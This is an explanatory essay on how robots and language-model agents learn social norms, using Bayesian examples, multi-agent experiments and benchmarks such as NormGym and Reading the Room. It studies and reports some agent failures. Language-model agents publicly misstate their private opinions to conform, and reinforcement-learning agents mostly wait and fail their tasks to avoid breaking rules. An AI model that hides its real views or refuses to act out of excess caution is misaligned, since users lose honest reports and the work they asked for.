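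Only the first design has separate values for prevalence and demand, and as of 2020 its designers had not fully tested it. They had begun work on a Norm Learning Game, in which a person tells the program where it is and gives it a task, such as taking medicine to a patient's room. The program proposes a series of actions, and the person corrects it if it has misidentified the context, missed a norm or given one the wrong strength. The first version uses text, and the designers were also developing one in virtual reality.

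Disapproval is scarce, but in the game the program can propose entering a patient's room without knocking and receive an objection before any patient has suffered. The teachers only say what the robot ought to do, so it would still have to observe nurses at work to learn how many actually knock.

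## Inferring a rule from obedience and from punishment

A robot that watches nurses at work may find that nearly all of them knock before entering a patient's room. It would still have to work out whether the hospital has a rule about knocking or the nurses simply prefer to knock. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it a way to do this. The formula is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and evidence changes the odds as follows:

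odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if there is a rule) / P(evidence if there is no rule)

### Eight people and a lawn

Suppose a newcomer to a university sees eight people walk round a lawn instead of across it. If there is a rule against crossing, each person goes round with probability 0.95. If there is no rule, each still goes round with probability 0.7, perhaps to keep their shoes dry. Each person who goes round multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, so all eight multiply them by about 11.5. If the newcomer started with odds of 1 to 4 that there was a rule, they should now put the probability at 74%.

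A single rebuke can be stronger evidence of a rule than obedience is. Suppose that when a person crosses the lawn, somebody rebukes them half the time if there is a rule, but only one time in 100 if there isn't. A rebuke then multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.5/0.01, or 50, and raises its probability from 20% to 93%. It would take 13 people walking round the lawn to have the same effect.

However, somebody has to cross before anyone can rebuke them, and crossing is evidence against a rule. Its probability is 0.05 with a rule and 0.3 without one, so it divides the odds by six. For a newcomer who starts at 20%, the results are these:

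| What the newcomer sees | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people go round | 11.5 | 74% |
| A rebuke, leaving aside the crossing | 50 | 93% |
| One person crosses and somebody rebukes them | 8.3 | 68% |
| One person crosses and nobody objects | 0.08 | 2% |
| Eight go round, then one crosses and somebody rebukes them | 96 | 96% |

The rebuke counts in full when the newcomer is the one who crosses, because the newcomer's own choice is no evidence about the rule.

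The estimate from the eight people depends heavily on what they would do without a rule. If the lawn were a useful short cut and only 30% would otherwise go round, eight people going round would multiply the odds of a rule by about 10,000. If the lawn were flooded and 95% would go round anyway, the odds would not change. To tell a rule from a shared preference, a learner therefore needs some idea of what people want. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. Eight friends who follow the one in front are hardly better evidence than one person.

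A learner does best when it uses both obedience and violations. *A Bayesian approach to norm identification* points out that methods that learn only from violations fail where people usually comply, while those that learn only from compliance fail where people usually break the rule.

### How people separate rules from desires

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong treat norms and desires as alternative explanations for the same act. Someone who returns a tray in a cafeteria may like doing so or may be following a norm. Because a norm applies to everybody in the place, while desires differ from person to person, an observer can combine evidence from several people to judge whether a norm exists.

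The researchers showed 200 Americans two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table after a meal, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery throws crumpled paper on the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. For each story, some participants estimated how likely the characters were to act in various ways, depending on whether there was a norm and whether the characters wanted to act that way. The researchers used these estimates in several models and compared the predictions with the judgments of other participants, who inferred the norm and the desires from the characters' actions.

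The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and those judgments:

| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms shape desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires are separate, and both affect actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

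Participants thought a norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. They also thought people would be more likely to want the tray returned if there was a norm. They expected the norm to make a character more likely to comply or object, whatever that character wanted. These answers support the model in the top row, which also had the highest average correlation over the two stories. But its average was 0.939 and the next best was 0.931, and it did worse than both of its main rivals in the tray story. Tan and Ong suggest that people may differ in how they think norms work, which would make the models hard to tell apart. The experiment is much better evidence that people consider both norms and desires than for any particular connection between them.

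Trays and litter are familiar, so many participants were sure of the norm before anybody had acted. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, used an unfamiliar behaviour instead. In one experiment, 32 people watched four cartoon characters cross part of a screen, in a straight line or by jumping. When one of the four moved in a straight line, participants put the chance that there was a norm for doing so at 32% on average. When all four did, the average was 85%. Participants' estimates of the chance that a fifth character wanted to move in a straight line rose less, from 55% to 74%.

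This time, the model that keeps norms and desires separate fitted best. Duan and colleagues think people come to want what a familiar norm requires, but that a few seconds of animation is too short for this to happen. They may be right, though the cartoon characters also never objected to anything. Participants inferred a norm from regular behaviour alone, as people often do when they assume that what is common is approved. The researchers had told them the questions would be about group norms, which probably encouraged this inference.

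In both studies, the models used people's own estimates as inputs. A good fit therefore means that people's judgments are consistent with one another, but those judgments could still be wrong about the norm. Some people also find a rebuke less convincing than the newcomer at the lawn does. According to *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, children who happen to observe a group give more weight to what its members do than to their disapproval.

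### Agents that assume a shared set of rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that make this kind of inference about a set of rules they assume everyone shares, while also pursuing their own rewards. The agents play a *Markov game*, in which they all act at each step, the next state of the world depends on the current state and their actions, and each agent receives a reward. The researchers extend the standard game by giving each agent beliefs about which rules the others follow and by reducing its reward whenever it breaks a rule it believes in. Because of this loss, the agents comply without the threat of punishment.

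An agent gains 1 point for eating an apple. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Agents can clean the river and pay one another in apples. Some land is marked as belonging to a particular agent, but others can walk onto it unless they believe in a rule against doing so. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", so a rule can apply to just one role.

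A prohibition rules out an action with a certain effect, such as moving to a spot with an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. A learner starts with a belief of 5% in each of the 68 candidate rules the researchers listed, and in the main experiments it follows a rule once its belief reaches 95%.

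To update its belief in a rule *ν*, the learner works out how another agent would behave if *ν* were the only rule. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the other agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, minus any loss for breaking *ν*. It then assumes that agents usually choose the better actions but sometimes don't:

P(*a* given *s* and *ν*) is proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)).

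Leaving aside what happens afterwards, suppose an agent can take or leave an apple on someone else's land. Without a rule, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the agent leaves it with a probability of 1/(1 + *e*), or 27%. With a rule, the 1-point loss for breaking it cancels the gain, so the agent leaves the apple half the time. Each apple it leaves therefore multiplies the odds that there is a rule by about 1.86, and each one it takes divides them by about 1.46. Raising the probability of a rule from 5% to 95% requires a 361-fold increase in the odds, which takes ten apples left and none taken.

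The newcomer at the lawn had to guess these probabilities, but the learner calculates them. To do so, it needs to see everything the others do and have a fairly accurate model of them and of the world.

The learner also simplifies the problem in two ways. It treats the others as if they knew the rules for certain, so it doesn't have to estimate what each of them believes. And it updates its belief in each rule separately, rather than in every possible set of rules, because 68 rules can form about 300 billion billion sets.

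Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define belief in a rule as belief that agents will almost always comply with it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents estimate what Malle and colleagues call prevalence, and the built-in loss takes the place of demand. The agents would have trouble learning a rule like the speed limit, which many people demand and many break. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that adding sanctions to the game would give agents both evidence of a rule and a reason to obey it.

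### What a newcomer learns in 300 steps

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while agents that learn only from rewards and sanctions need millions. By the end of a run, it had found an average of 83% of the rules in force.

But only 32% of the rules the learner had accepted were in force, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. On average, it had accepted about 13 rules, nine of them imaginary. Some of the imaginary rules came from situations that never arose. For example, the other agents kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden then. A care-home robot would make the same mistake if it decided that singing in the lift was forbidden because nobody had done it. Such a rule is harmless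 until the river gets that dirty, when it would give the learner a reason to stand still instead of going to clean it.

Other imaginary rules overlapped with real ones. An agent that cleans the river when it is 45% dirty could be following a rule to clean it above 30% or a rule to clean it above 40%. Because the learner updates its belief in each rule separately, it counts the behaviour as full evidence for both.

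The learner also missed a real rule. The rule required farmers to pay the cleaner, but they had to chase it to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this rule was only 40%, because it treated these failures as evidence that there was no rule.

Agents earned more in total when they followed the five rules, and fewer apple fields dried up. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. The rules against picking apples where few were left made little difference, perhaps because agents lost about as much by leaving the apples as they gained later.

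### Passing rules to the next generation

In another experiment, agents died after a fixed number of steps, and newcomers who believed in hardly any rules replaced them. There were six agents, two in each role, and only three knew the rules at the start. Each run covered three generations.

A rule against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations did not survive reliably even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from all five other agents, but a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner.

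The way agents handled uncertainty made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent drew a new selection of rules to follow, and its chance of drawing a rule equalled its degree of belief in that rule. An agent that is 80% sure of an obligation has only about a 51% chance of drawing it three times in a row, so it will often abandon a task that takes 30 steps. Other agents then see less compliance and become less sure of the obligation. Even agents that knew the obligations at the start eventually forgot them.

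### Rules that exist because agents believe in them

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran the game with three learners and no experienced agents. There are 68 candidate rules, each with a 5% starting probability, so an agent begins by following three or four drawn at random. When the others see it give something up, they infer that a rule may be the reason and follow that rule more often themselves, which strengthens the first agent's belief in it.

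The agents came to agree on some rules this way, many of them silly. In 8 of the 13 runs, they came to believe that nobody should move while the river was more than 55% dirty. In 6 runs, they believed that nobody should move while facing east. A rule to sanction anyone who broke a rule was also a candidate, but it was not among the ten that emerged most often.

Once all three agents believe in a rule, they mostly follow it, so the mistaken belief becomes partly true. A fourth agent that infers the rule from their behaviour will predict them correctly. But none of the agents would object to a violation. By the definition of Malle and colleagues, they have the regular behaviour without the demand to conform, although each acts as if there were a norm.

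People can also sustain a rule by wrongly believing that others demand it. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most people privately hold an opinion, wrongly think that most others hold the opposite, and act against their own view. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied this among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

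The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the men who had learned the figure reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The study was too small to establish whether more of the informed men's wives had found one.

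These men were right about how others behaved. In a national survey, only 4% of young married men had a wife working outside the home. But they wrongly inferred disapproval from this, and a newcomer using Bayes' rule could easily make the same mistake. The assumption that others know the rules also does the most harm here. If each man is only guessing what his neighbours think, a hundred men who conform provide far less evidence than they would if they knew the rules.

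YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, looked for pluralistic ignorance among language-model agents. Groups of 20 discussed policies such as phasing out petrol leaf blowers, with 16 agents instructed to oppose the policy privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents made only neutral or supportive statements in public. Most of the conformity remained when YS removed the instruction to fit in and the statement that others seemed supportive. In the three models YS questioned after the discussion, opponents estimated on average that between 42% and 66% of the group opposed the policy, when the true figure was 80%.

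Correcting the agents' beliefs worked less well than it had in Riyadh. When one agent announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, opposition rose sharply in 25% of the discussions among GPT-4o agents and in none among Kimi-K2.7 agents. When a GPT-4o agent instead voiced its own doubts, opposition rose sharply in 48% of discussions. Since the agents had been instructed to hold their private opinions, they may only have been acting out how they expected people to behave in a meeting.

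### Divided communities and selective enforcement

A learner that assumes people share a set of rules can apply what it learns from one person to everybody else. If any rule at the lawn were private to each person, seeing somebody go round would raise the chance that this person had a rule from 20% to 25%, and the newcomer would learn nothing about the next person. If any rule is shared, seeing eight people go round raises the chance that there is one to 74%.

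The same assumption misleads a learner when a community is divided. Suppose half of the people at the university have a rule against crossing the lawn and half don't. Of 200 people, about 165 will go round and 35 will cross. A newcomer that considers only two possibilities, that everyone has the rule or that no one does, will put the chance of a rule at about one in a million, although 100 of the 200 people have it. More observations would make the newcomer more confident that there is no rule.

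The newcomer can avoid this error if it can tell the groups apart, for instance if the rule applies only to staff and staff wear badges. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can learn rules for visible roles, but they then have fewer examples of each, which is partly why they forgot the cleaners' duties. If nothing marks the groups, a learner has to discover them from behaviour. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes methods that look for subgroups by clustering agents that behave or move alike.

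Selective enforcement causes a similar problem. Suppose people at the university rebuke students who cross the lawn but never rebuke professors. The newcomer sees a student cross and receive a rebuke, which multiplies its odds that a general rule exists by 8.3. It then sees a professor cross without anyone objecting, which multiplies those odds by 0.08. The newcomer ends up giving a general rule a probability of 15%, slightly lower than at the start, even though a strict rule applies to students.

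People also interpret a rebuke according to the motives they attribute to the person who gives it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, invented societies in which an authority could punish an unfamiliar act such as "daxing". Participants who thought the authority cared about justice took punishment as a sign that the act was wrong, while those who thought it didn't care much about justice learned less from the same punishment. When participants were unsure about the act, they learned more if the authority punished an ally than if it punished a competitor.

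In a further experiment, participants saw the authority harshly punish daxing four times. Some had read beforehand that daxing was harmful, and others that it was harmless. Afterwards, the two groups still disagreed about whether daxing was wrong, by about 2 points on a 7-point scale. They had also come to disagree, by about 1.7 points, about whether the authority cared about justice. A third group, who knew nothing about daxing but had read that the authority was just, ended up agreeing with those who thought daxing was harmful.

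Radkani and colleagues found that a Bayesian model predicted this pattern, so people can reason sensibly from the same punishments and still disagree. A newcomer at the lawn should also consider who is scolding. If a caretaker dislikes students and would scold one for crossing 20% of the time even without a rule, the rebuke multiplies the odds of a rule by only 2.5. Ignoring the crossing itself as evidence, this raises the chance from 20% to 38%, instead of to 93%.

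## Language-model agents as newcomers: telling an enforced rule from a habit

The newcomer at the lawn knew how likely people were to walk around it if there was a rule and if there wasn't. A language-model agent isn't given these probabilities, but it has been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in libraries, queues and other people's homes. Some researchers therefore test whether models apply norms that were probably in their training text, while others test whether models can learn a rule that is new to them.

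### Norms the models have read about

In *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), models are shown short first-person videos. For each video, the model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the right choice is to get to dry ground first instead of stepping straight in or moving away.

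There are 1,853 such questions, and two people checked the answer to each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%. Without the video, Gemini scored 22.1%, so it could not work out the answers from the wording of the questions alone. All the models in the study are now old.

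In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had models plan actions instead of choosing answers. The model sees a first-person view of a simulated scene and receives an ordinary goal, such as picking up a toy from a delivery point where people are queueing. The instructions leave out the relevant norm. In each of the 550 scenes, the model can reach the goal with or without breaking the norm.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A general reminder, such as one to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The models stayed out of a private bedroom only 0.7% of the time without a reminder, but 71.3% of the time when given the rule. In the queueing scenes, compliance was only 32% even with the rule, so some of the failures have little to do with whether the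 models know the norm.

Further tests suggest that Gemini 3 Pro had learned the rules but failed to identify when they applied. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts of the scene raised it to 67.1%, almost as much as stating the rule (70.4%). However, some of these descriptions included more than facts. The one for the bedroom also contained an instruction to consider whether to go in.

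Neither test separates what people do from what they demand. The people who checked the answers in Rezaei and colleagues' study may have thought an action appropriate because most hikers would take it, or because the partner would resent anything else. In Zhao and colleagues' scenes, the designers decided what the norm was. One goal is to eat some bread from a plate, and not washing the plate afterwards counts as a violation. No model washed it without a prompt. But many people leave a plate for later, and nothing in the scene shows whether anyone in the household would mind.

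A model could do well on both tests and still not know how to act in a community with unusual rules. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough to align AI with a society, because the society's norms change. This is why Hadfield and colleagues emphasize normative competence. An agent that can learn from sanctions can learn a rule it has not heard of before.

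### Fifty arbitrary rules

*NormGym* tests this ability with 50 rules that a model is unlikely to have read about. The newcomer joins between five and nine other agents on a grid laid out as a café. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt, and at every step it moves one square or waits. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. It is physically able to break the rule, but whenever any agent does so, a red cross that everyone can see appears beside that agent for one step.

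The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. At each step it writes down its best guess and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer can observe violations. The researchers then freeze the newcomer's final guess and test it in new situations, where the shortest route to the goal always breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a single violation.

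The table gives the percentage of successful tests in the café for each family of rules:

| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 84.8 |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
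| Allocation | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| All 50 rules | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 |

The task was easy for Claude Opus 5, which completed 95.7% of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of its tests when it had to learn the rule and 9% when it already knew it, so most of its failures came from not learning the rule properly. The four smaller models almost always failed. In unfamiliar layouts, such as a bank or a library, Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time, so what it learned was not specific to the café.

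The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. Each model learned each rule only once and relied on the same guess in all three café tests that followed, so the 150 tests amount to little more than 50 independent trials.

People's score of 88% counts only the best performance on each rule. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 rules, so each rule had about four attempts. If each attempt simply succeeded or failed, and a typical person succeeded 41% of the time, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The researchers wanted to show that people can solve the tasks, and the score does show that, but it does not show that an ordinary person would do better than Opus 5.

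### Learning from one's own sanctions and from other people's

The models' guesses improved most after they received a cross themselves, less after someone else received one, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept breaking rules and receiving crosses, but their guesses improved little.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a cross. Every violation in this world brings a cross, so one such move should have been enough to reject the rule. Even if the group had punished only 4% of violations, the rate at which passengers in Athens object to littering, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 1,200. The model abandoned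 the rule only when it received a cross for a move of its own.

The prompts may be partly to blame. At each step the model is given an image showing any new crosses, along with notes on the previous ten steps. The notes record where everybody stood and whether the model received a cross, but not whether anyone else did. They also list up to five of the model's older violations. If the model doesn't mention somebody else's cross in its reasoning, it has no record of it one step later. The human participants could rely on memory, and most said they had relied on watching others or on both kinds of evidence equally. The experiment would be worth repeating with notes that list everybody's crosses.

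Watching others comply should be useful too. Suppose the café has three equally convenient doors and five agents in a row leave by the left one. Without a rule or a shared habit, this would happen about once in 243 times. The newcomer can conclude that the others have some reason to use the left door, but not that they would punish anyone for using another. If the agent that ignores the rule then leaves by the right-hand door and receives a cross, there is a rule; if it receives none, the others just have a habit. A newcomer that combines the two kinds of evidence can learn the rule without breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, choosing from a list of possible rules, found most of the real ones just by watching others comply.

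A machine that learns mainly from its own violations would be a nuisance in a real community. A robot in a care home, for example, would have to walk in on residents to learn that it should knock. It would also learn slowly where people object as rarely as they did in the Athens metro, whereas in *NormGym* it would learn at once. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback is noisier than the feedback they used.

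They also tried to train the ability directly. They took a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained it on 33 of the rules, one family at a time, before testing it on the other 17. These are the percentages of successful tests in the café, alongside the model's accuracy on the exercises themselves:

| Training exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 |
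| Pick the rule from a list | 16.6 | 47.0 | 3.9 |
| Choose a move that complies | 26.0 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the rule | 53.4 | 79.9 | 0 |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7 | 70.2 | 13.7 |

The model got much better at every exercise, but little of this improvement carried over. The 13.7% is seven successes in 51 tests. Even after training, the model could judge another agent's move when asked, but it hardly revised its own guesses about the rule when it saw others comply or receive crosses. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

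### A community that punishes with silence

In *Reading the Room*, a group of language models debates difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both GPT-5 Nano, enforce a writing rule that the newcomer, a weaker model called Gemma 3 4B, hasn't been given. The rule might be to include a lightning-bolt emoji, or to write "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. If not, they reply "No response."

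The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions. When it had nothing but a memory of past discussions, it largely failed to learn the rules, and replacing it with Claude Sonnet didn't help much. The researchers therefore added a module, usually running on another model, that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They compared four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to match the way the members write.
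- *Infer + Edit* puts the rule into words first, using only members' messages.
- *Contrastive* compares members' messages with newcomer messages that the members refused to answer.
- *Theory of Mind* estimates what each member believes the rule to be.

Direct Edit did best, following the rule in about 61% of messages without trying to state it. The choice of underlying model mattered at least as much as the choice of module. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B averaged about 69%, and those on Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35%. Rules that only required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61%. Rules that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, were the hardest, at 17%. Some of these failures are probably due to miscounting rather than to not identifying the rule.

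The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. In one example, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the members' quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The module concluded that every response must contain all four. In general, the better a module followed the rule, the more often it also copied the quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules copied somewhat less, which suggests that paying attention to refusals helps.

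### Why the two studies disagree about habits

*NormGym* also tested whether unenforced habits mislead a newcomer, and the result was much more encouraging. For eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, the researchers gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as using the same exit or pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of the eight rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule.

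The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | *NormGym* | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly smaller models |
| Who has the habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| Sanction | A red cross beside the violator | "No response." |
| Do other members break the rule? | At least one does | No |
| What counts against the newcomer | Breaking the real rule or not reaching its goals | Copying any quirk |

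The choice of these eight rules probably makes GPT-5.6 Sol look better than it is. It succeeded less than half the time over all 50 rules, and nobody knows how habits would affect it on a rule it finds difficult. Its results on the eight rules could hardly have improved, and some of the perfect scores may have been luck. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all six tests of a rule only 53% of the time. Chance could therefore explain part of the decline on two of the rules, but the habit evidently caused some confusion. When the rule was not to leave by the bottom door, the model took the others' pauses as signs of rules about queueing and giving way.

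A newcomer can also learn much more from a red cross than from a refusal. A red cross appears immediately after one move by one agent, so there are few possible reasons for it. A refusal applies to a whole message, which may lack a lightning bolt, a star and two unusual words at once. The debate's members always follow the rule, so the newcomer can't see anyone else refused either.

In another respect, the quirks in the debate should have been easier to dismiss. If one member writes "velmish" and the other doesn't, and both always get answers, the word can't be a rule for everybody. The newcomer could work this out just by noticing who uses the word. In the café, the agents all shared the extra habit, so GPT-5.6 Sol had no such clue.

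The researchers also asked for some of the copying. They instructed Direct Edit to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, and a member's habit of adding stars is one such pattern. Infer + Edit had to summarise a rule without seeing any refused messages, so it had no direct evidence of what the members enforced. The results for Contrastive and Theory of Mind are more informative, because both had examples of refused messages to compare and instructions to look for whatever set them apart.

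The scoring differs too. GPT-5.6 Sol could have paused after every move, like the others, and still passed, but the same behaviour would have counted as a failure in the debate.

To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to test the same models in both settings and change one thing at a time. Neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the results may already understate what the best models can do.

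### Is copying a quirk a mistake or a hedge?

*Over-imitation* is psychologists' term for copying behaviour that is neither useful nor required. Children do it a lot. A child who is shown how to get a toy out of a box, for instance, may also copy a pointless tap on the lid. *Reading the Room* cites research suggesting that children copy such actions because they take them to be norms. It also cites experiments by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied useless actions less when doing so had a downside for them. The paper argues that models lack this selectivity.

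A newcomer may have a good reason to copy, however. Suppose it sees the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and knows that exactly one of them is required but not which one. The members will always answer if it uses all four, but there is a 25% chance that they will refuse if it drops one. Since the extra items take up almost no space, the newcomer does best to use all four.

The same reasoning applies in the café, where an agent loses 20 points for breaking a rule and 0.1 for each step. A ten-step detour loses one point, so it is worth making if there is more than a 5% chance that the direct route breaks a rule. This may explain why the final guesses of Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, often contained four or more rules, and why 43% of the rules it stated had no basis in the real one. In one case it correctly described how to queue, then added several areas to keep out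 of and a particular way to leave. Most of these extra rules probably did little harm, as the model still reached nearly all its goals.

An agent can be too cautious about breaking rules. The researchers also trained simple reinforcement-learning programs for a million steps on each rule. These programs waited on more than half of their steps. In about a fifth of the tests they only waited, so they broke no rules but also failed to get their coffee.

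If a newcomer copies only as a hedge, it should copy less when copying leaves less room for other content. *Reading the Room* tested this by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded quirks. One was to begin with a Shakespearean sonnet, which would take up about half the limit. Another was to write a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. Both the newcomer and the module were told about the limit.

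Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model until then, they fell by more than half. A sensible hedger would have tested whether the sonnet was necessary. With four equally likely candidates, leaving one out has a 25% chance of causing a single refusal. If the members answer anyway, the newcomer can leave it out from then on. With 100 exchanges to go, the test is worth making if including the candidate loses the newcomer more than about 1/300 of the value of an answer, and giving up half the space in every message is surely a bigger loss than that.

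The result is evidence against hedging but doesn't rule it out. The researchers infer continued copying mainly from the fact that the models that had copied most before were also hurt most by the limit. But those models may be bad at keeping to a word limit, since they also did poorly on rules that required short messages. Direct Edit was still instructed to match the members' style, whether or not there was a limit. A module that stores only the last ten discussions may also lose the results of an experiment.

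The modules' own descriptions are better evidence of a mistake. In one case the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module wrote that every response must contain "velmish", which was only a quirk. If the module had been hedging, it would have included the star as well. The description with all four requirements is harder to interpret. Its "must" doesn't sound like a hedge, but the researchers had asked for a concrete instruction, which left the module little room to express doubt.

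A more direct test would be to ask the newcomer, for each thing it copies, how likely the members are to refuse a message without it. A newcomer that uses "velmish" only to be safe should rate a refusal as unlikely, while one that has mistaken the quirk for a rule should expect a refusal. The researchers could then remove the word from the newcomer's next message, let the members answer, and see whether the newcomer stops using it.

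A newcomer that copies a harmless quirk can affect the group, even if it copies only as a hedge. If one of two members writes "velmish" and a newcomer copies it, two out of three now do. The next newcomer has more reason to think it is a rule, and a few newcomers later nearly everybody may be writing it, although nobody asked them to. It would be worse if the newcomers also began to refuse messages without it. Neither study could test this, because the newcomer had no way to sanction anyone.

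A newcomer therefore needs to track how sure it is that a rule exists, because it should be surer before enforcing a rule than before following it. In the café, a 5% chance of a rule can justify a ten-step detour. In Köster's world of berries, agents gained from punishing others only if more than 57% of their targets had broken a taboo. If a robot leaves a café by the left door just in case there is a rule, it inconveniences hardly anyone, but customers would be right to resent it if it scolded them for using the other door.

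## The rolling stop: automated cars where common practice breaks the law

A newcomer to *NormGym*'s café could eventually learn which door to use, because every violation brought a red cross. American stop signs are harder to learn from. The law requires drivers to halt, but most slow down and keep rolling when nothing is coming, and the police seldom pull them over. The designers of an automated car have to decide whether it should obey the law or do what other drivers do.

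### How many drivers stop

Feest's *Compliance with Legal Regulations* describes what drivers did at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in early 1967. Feest sat in a parked car nearby and classified each stop, using a police brochure that defines a rolling stop as going through at 2 to 10 mph and a half stop as going through at 10 to 20 mph. The percentages depended heavily on whether other vehicles were crossing:

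| | Cross traffic | No cross traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 78 | 15 |
| Rolling stop | 21 | 58 |
| Half stop | 1 | 22 |
| No slowing | 0 | 5 |

Only 72 of these drivers met cross traffic, but Floyd Allport had published a count of more than 2,000 drivers who did in 1934, and almost the same share (75.5%) stopped fully. A textbook later used Allport's figures to illustrate that most people conform to rules. Feest's comparison suggests that most of those drivers stopped because of the traffic and would have rolled past the sign on an empty road. In Quebec between 1979 and 1985, only 12% to 33% of drivers stopped fully when nothing was crossing.

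More recently, cameras in Colorado recorded 44.5% of vehicles failing to stop properly at stop signs but only 1.7% running red lights, according to *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations*, by the campaign group Bicycle Colorado. The study covered 37 stop signs in places where residents had raised safety concerns, so the figures may not represent the whole state. The large difference between signs and lights is still a reason not to treat drivers as generally lawless.

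Police in Berkeley did little to enforce the full stop. In 1966 they issued 22,158 citations for moving violations, of which 617 were for stop signs. Feest alone saw more than 330 drivers fail to stop. Passengers may have influenced drivers, because 21% of drivers with a passenger stopped fully, compared with 10% of those driving alone. But people may also drive more carefully with someone else in the car.

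Feest suggests that a "living law" permits the rolling stop. About 76% of drivers complied with it by halting or rolling through slowly, though few made the full stop that the official rule requires. A stop sign therefore has both an official and an unofficial rule, much like a speed limit.

### Tesla's rolling-stop setting

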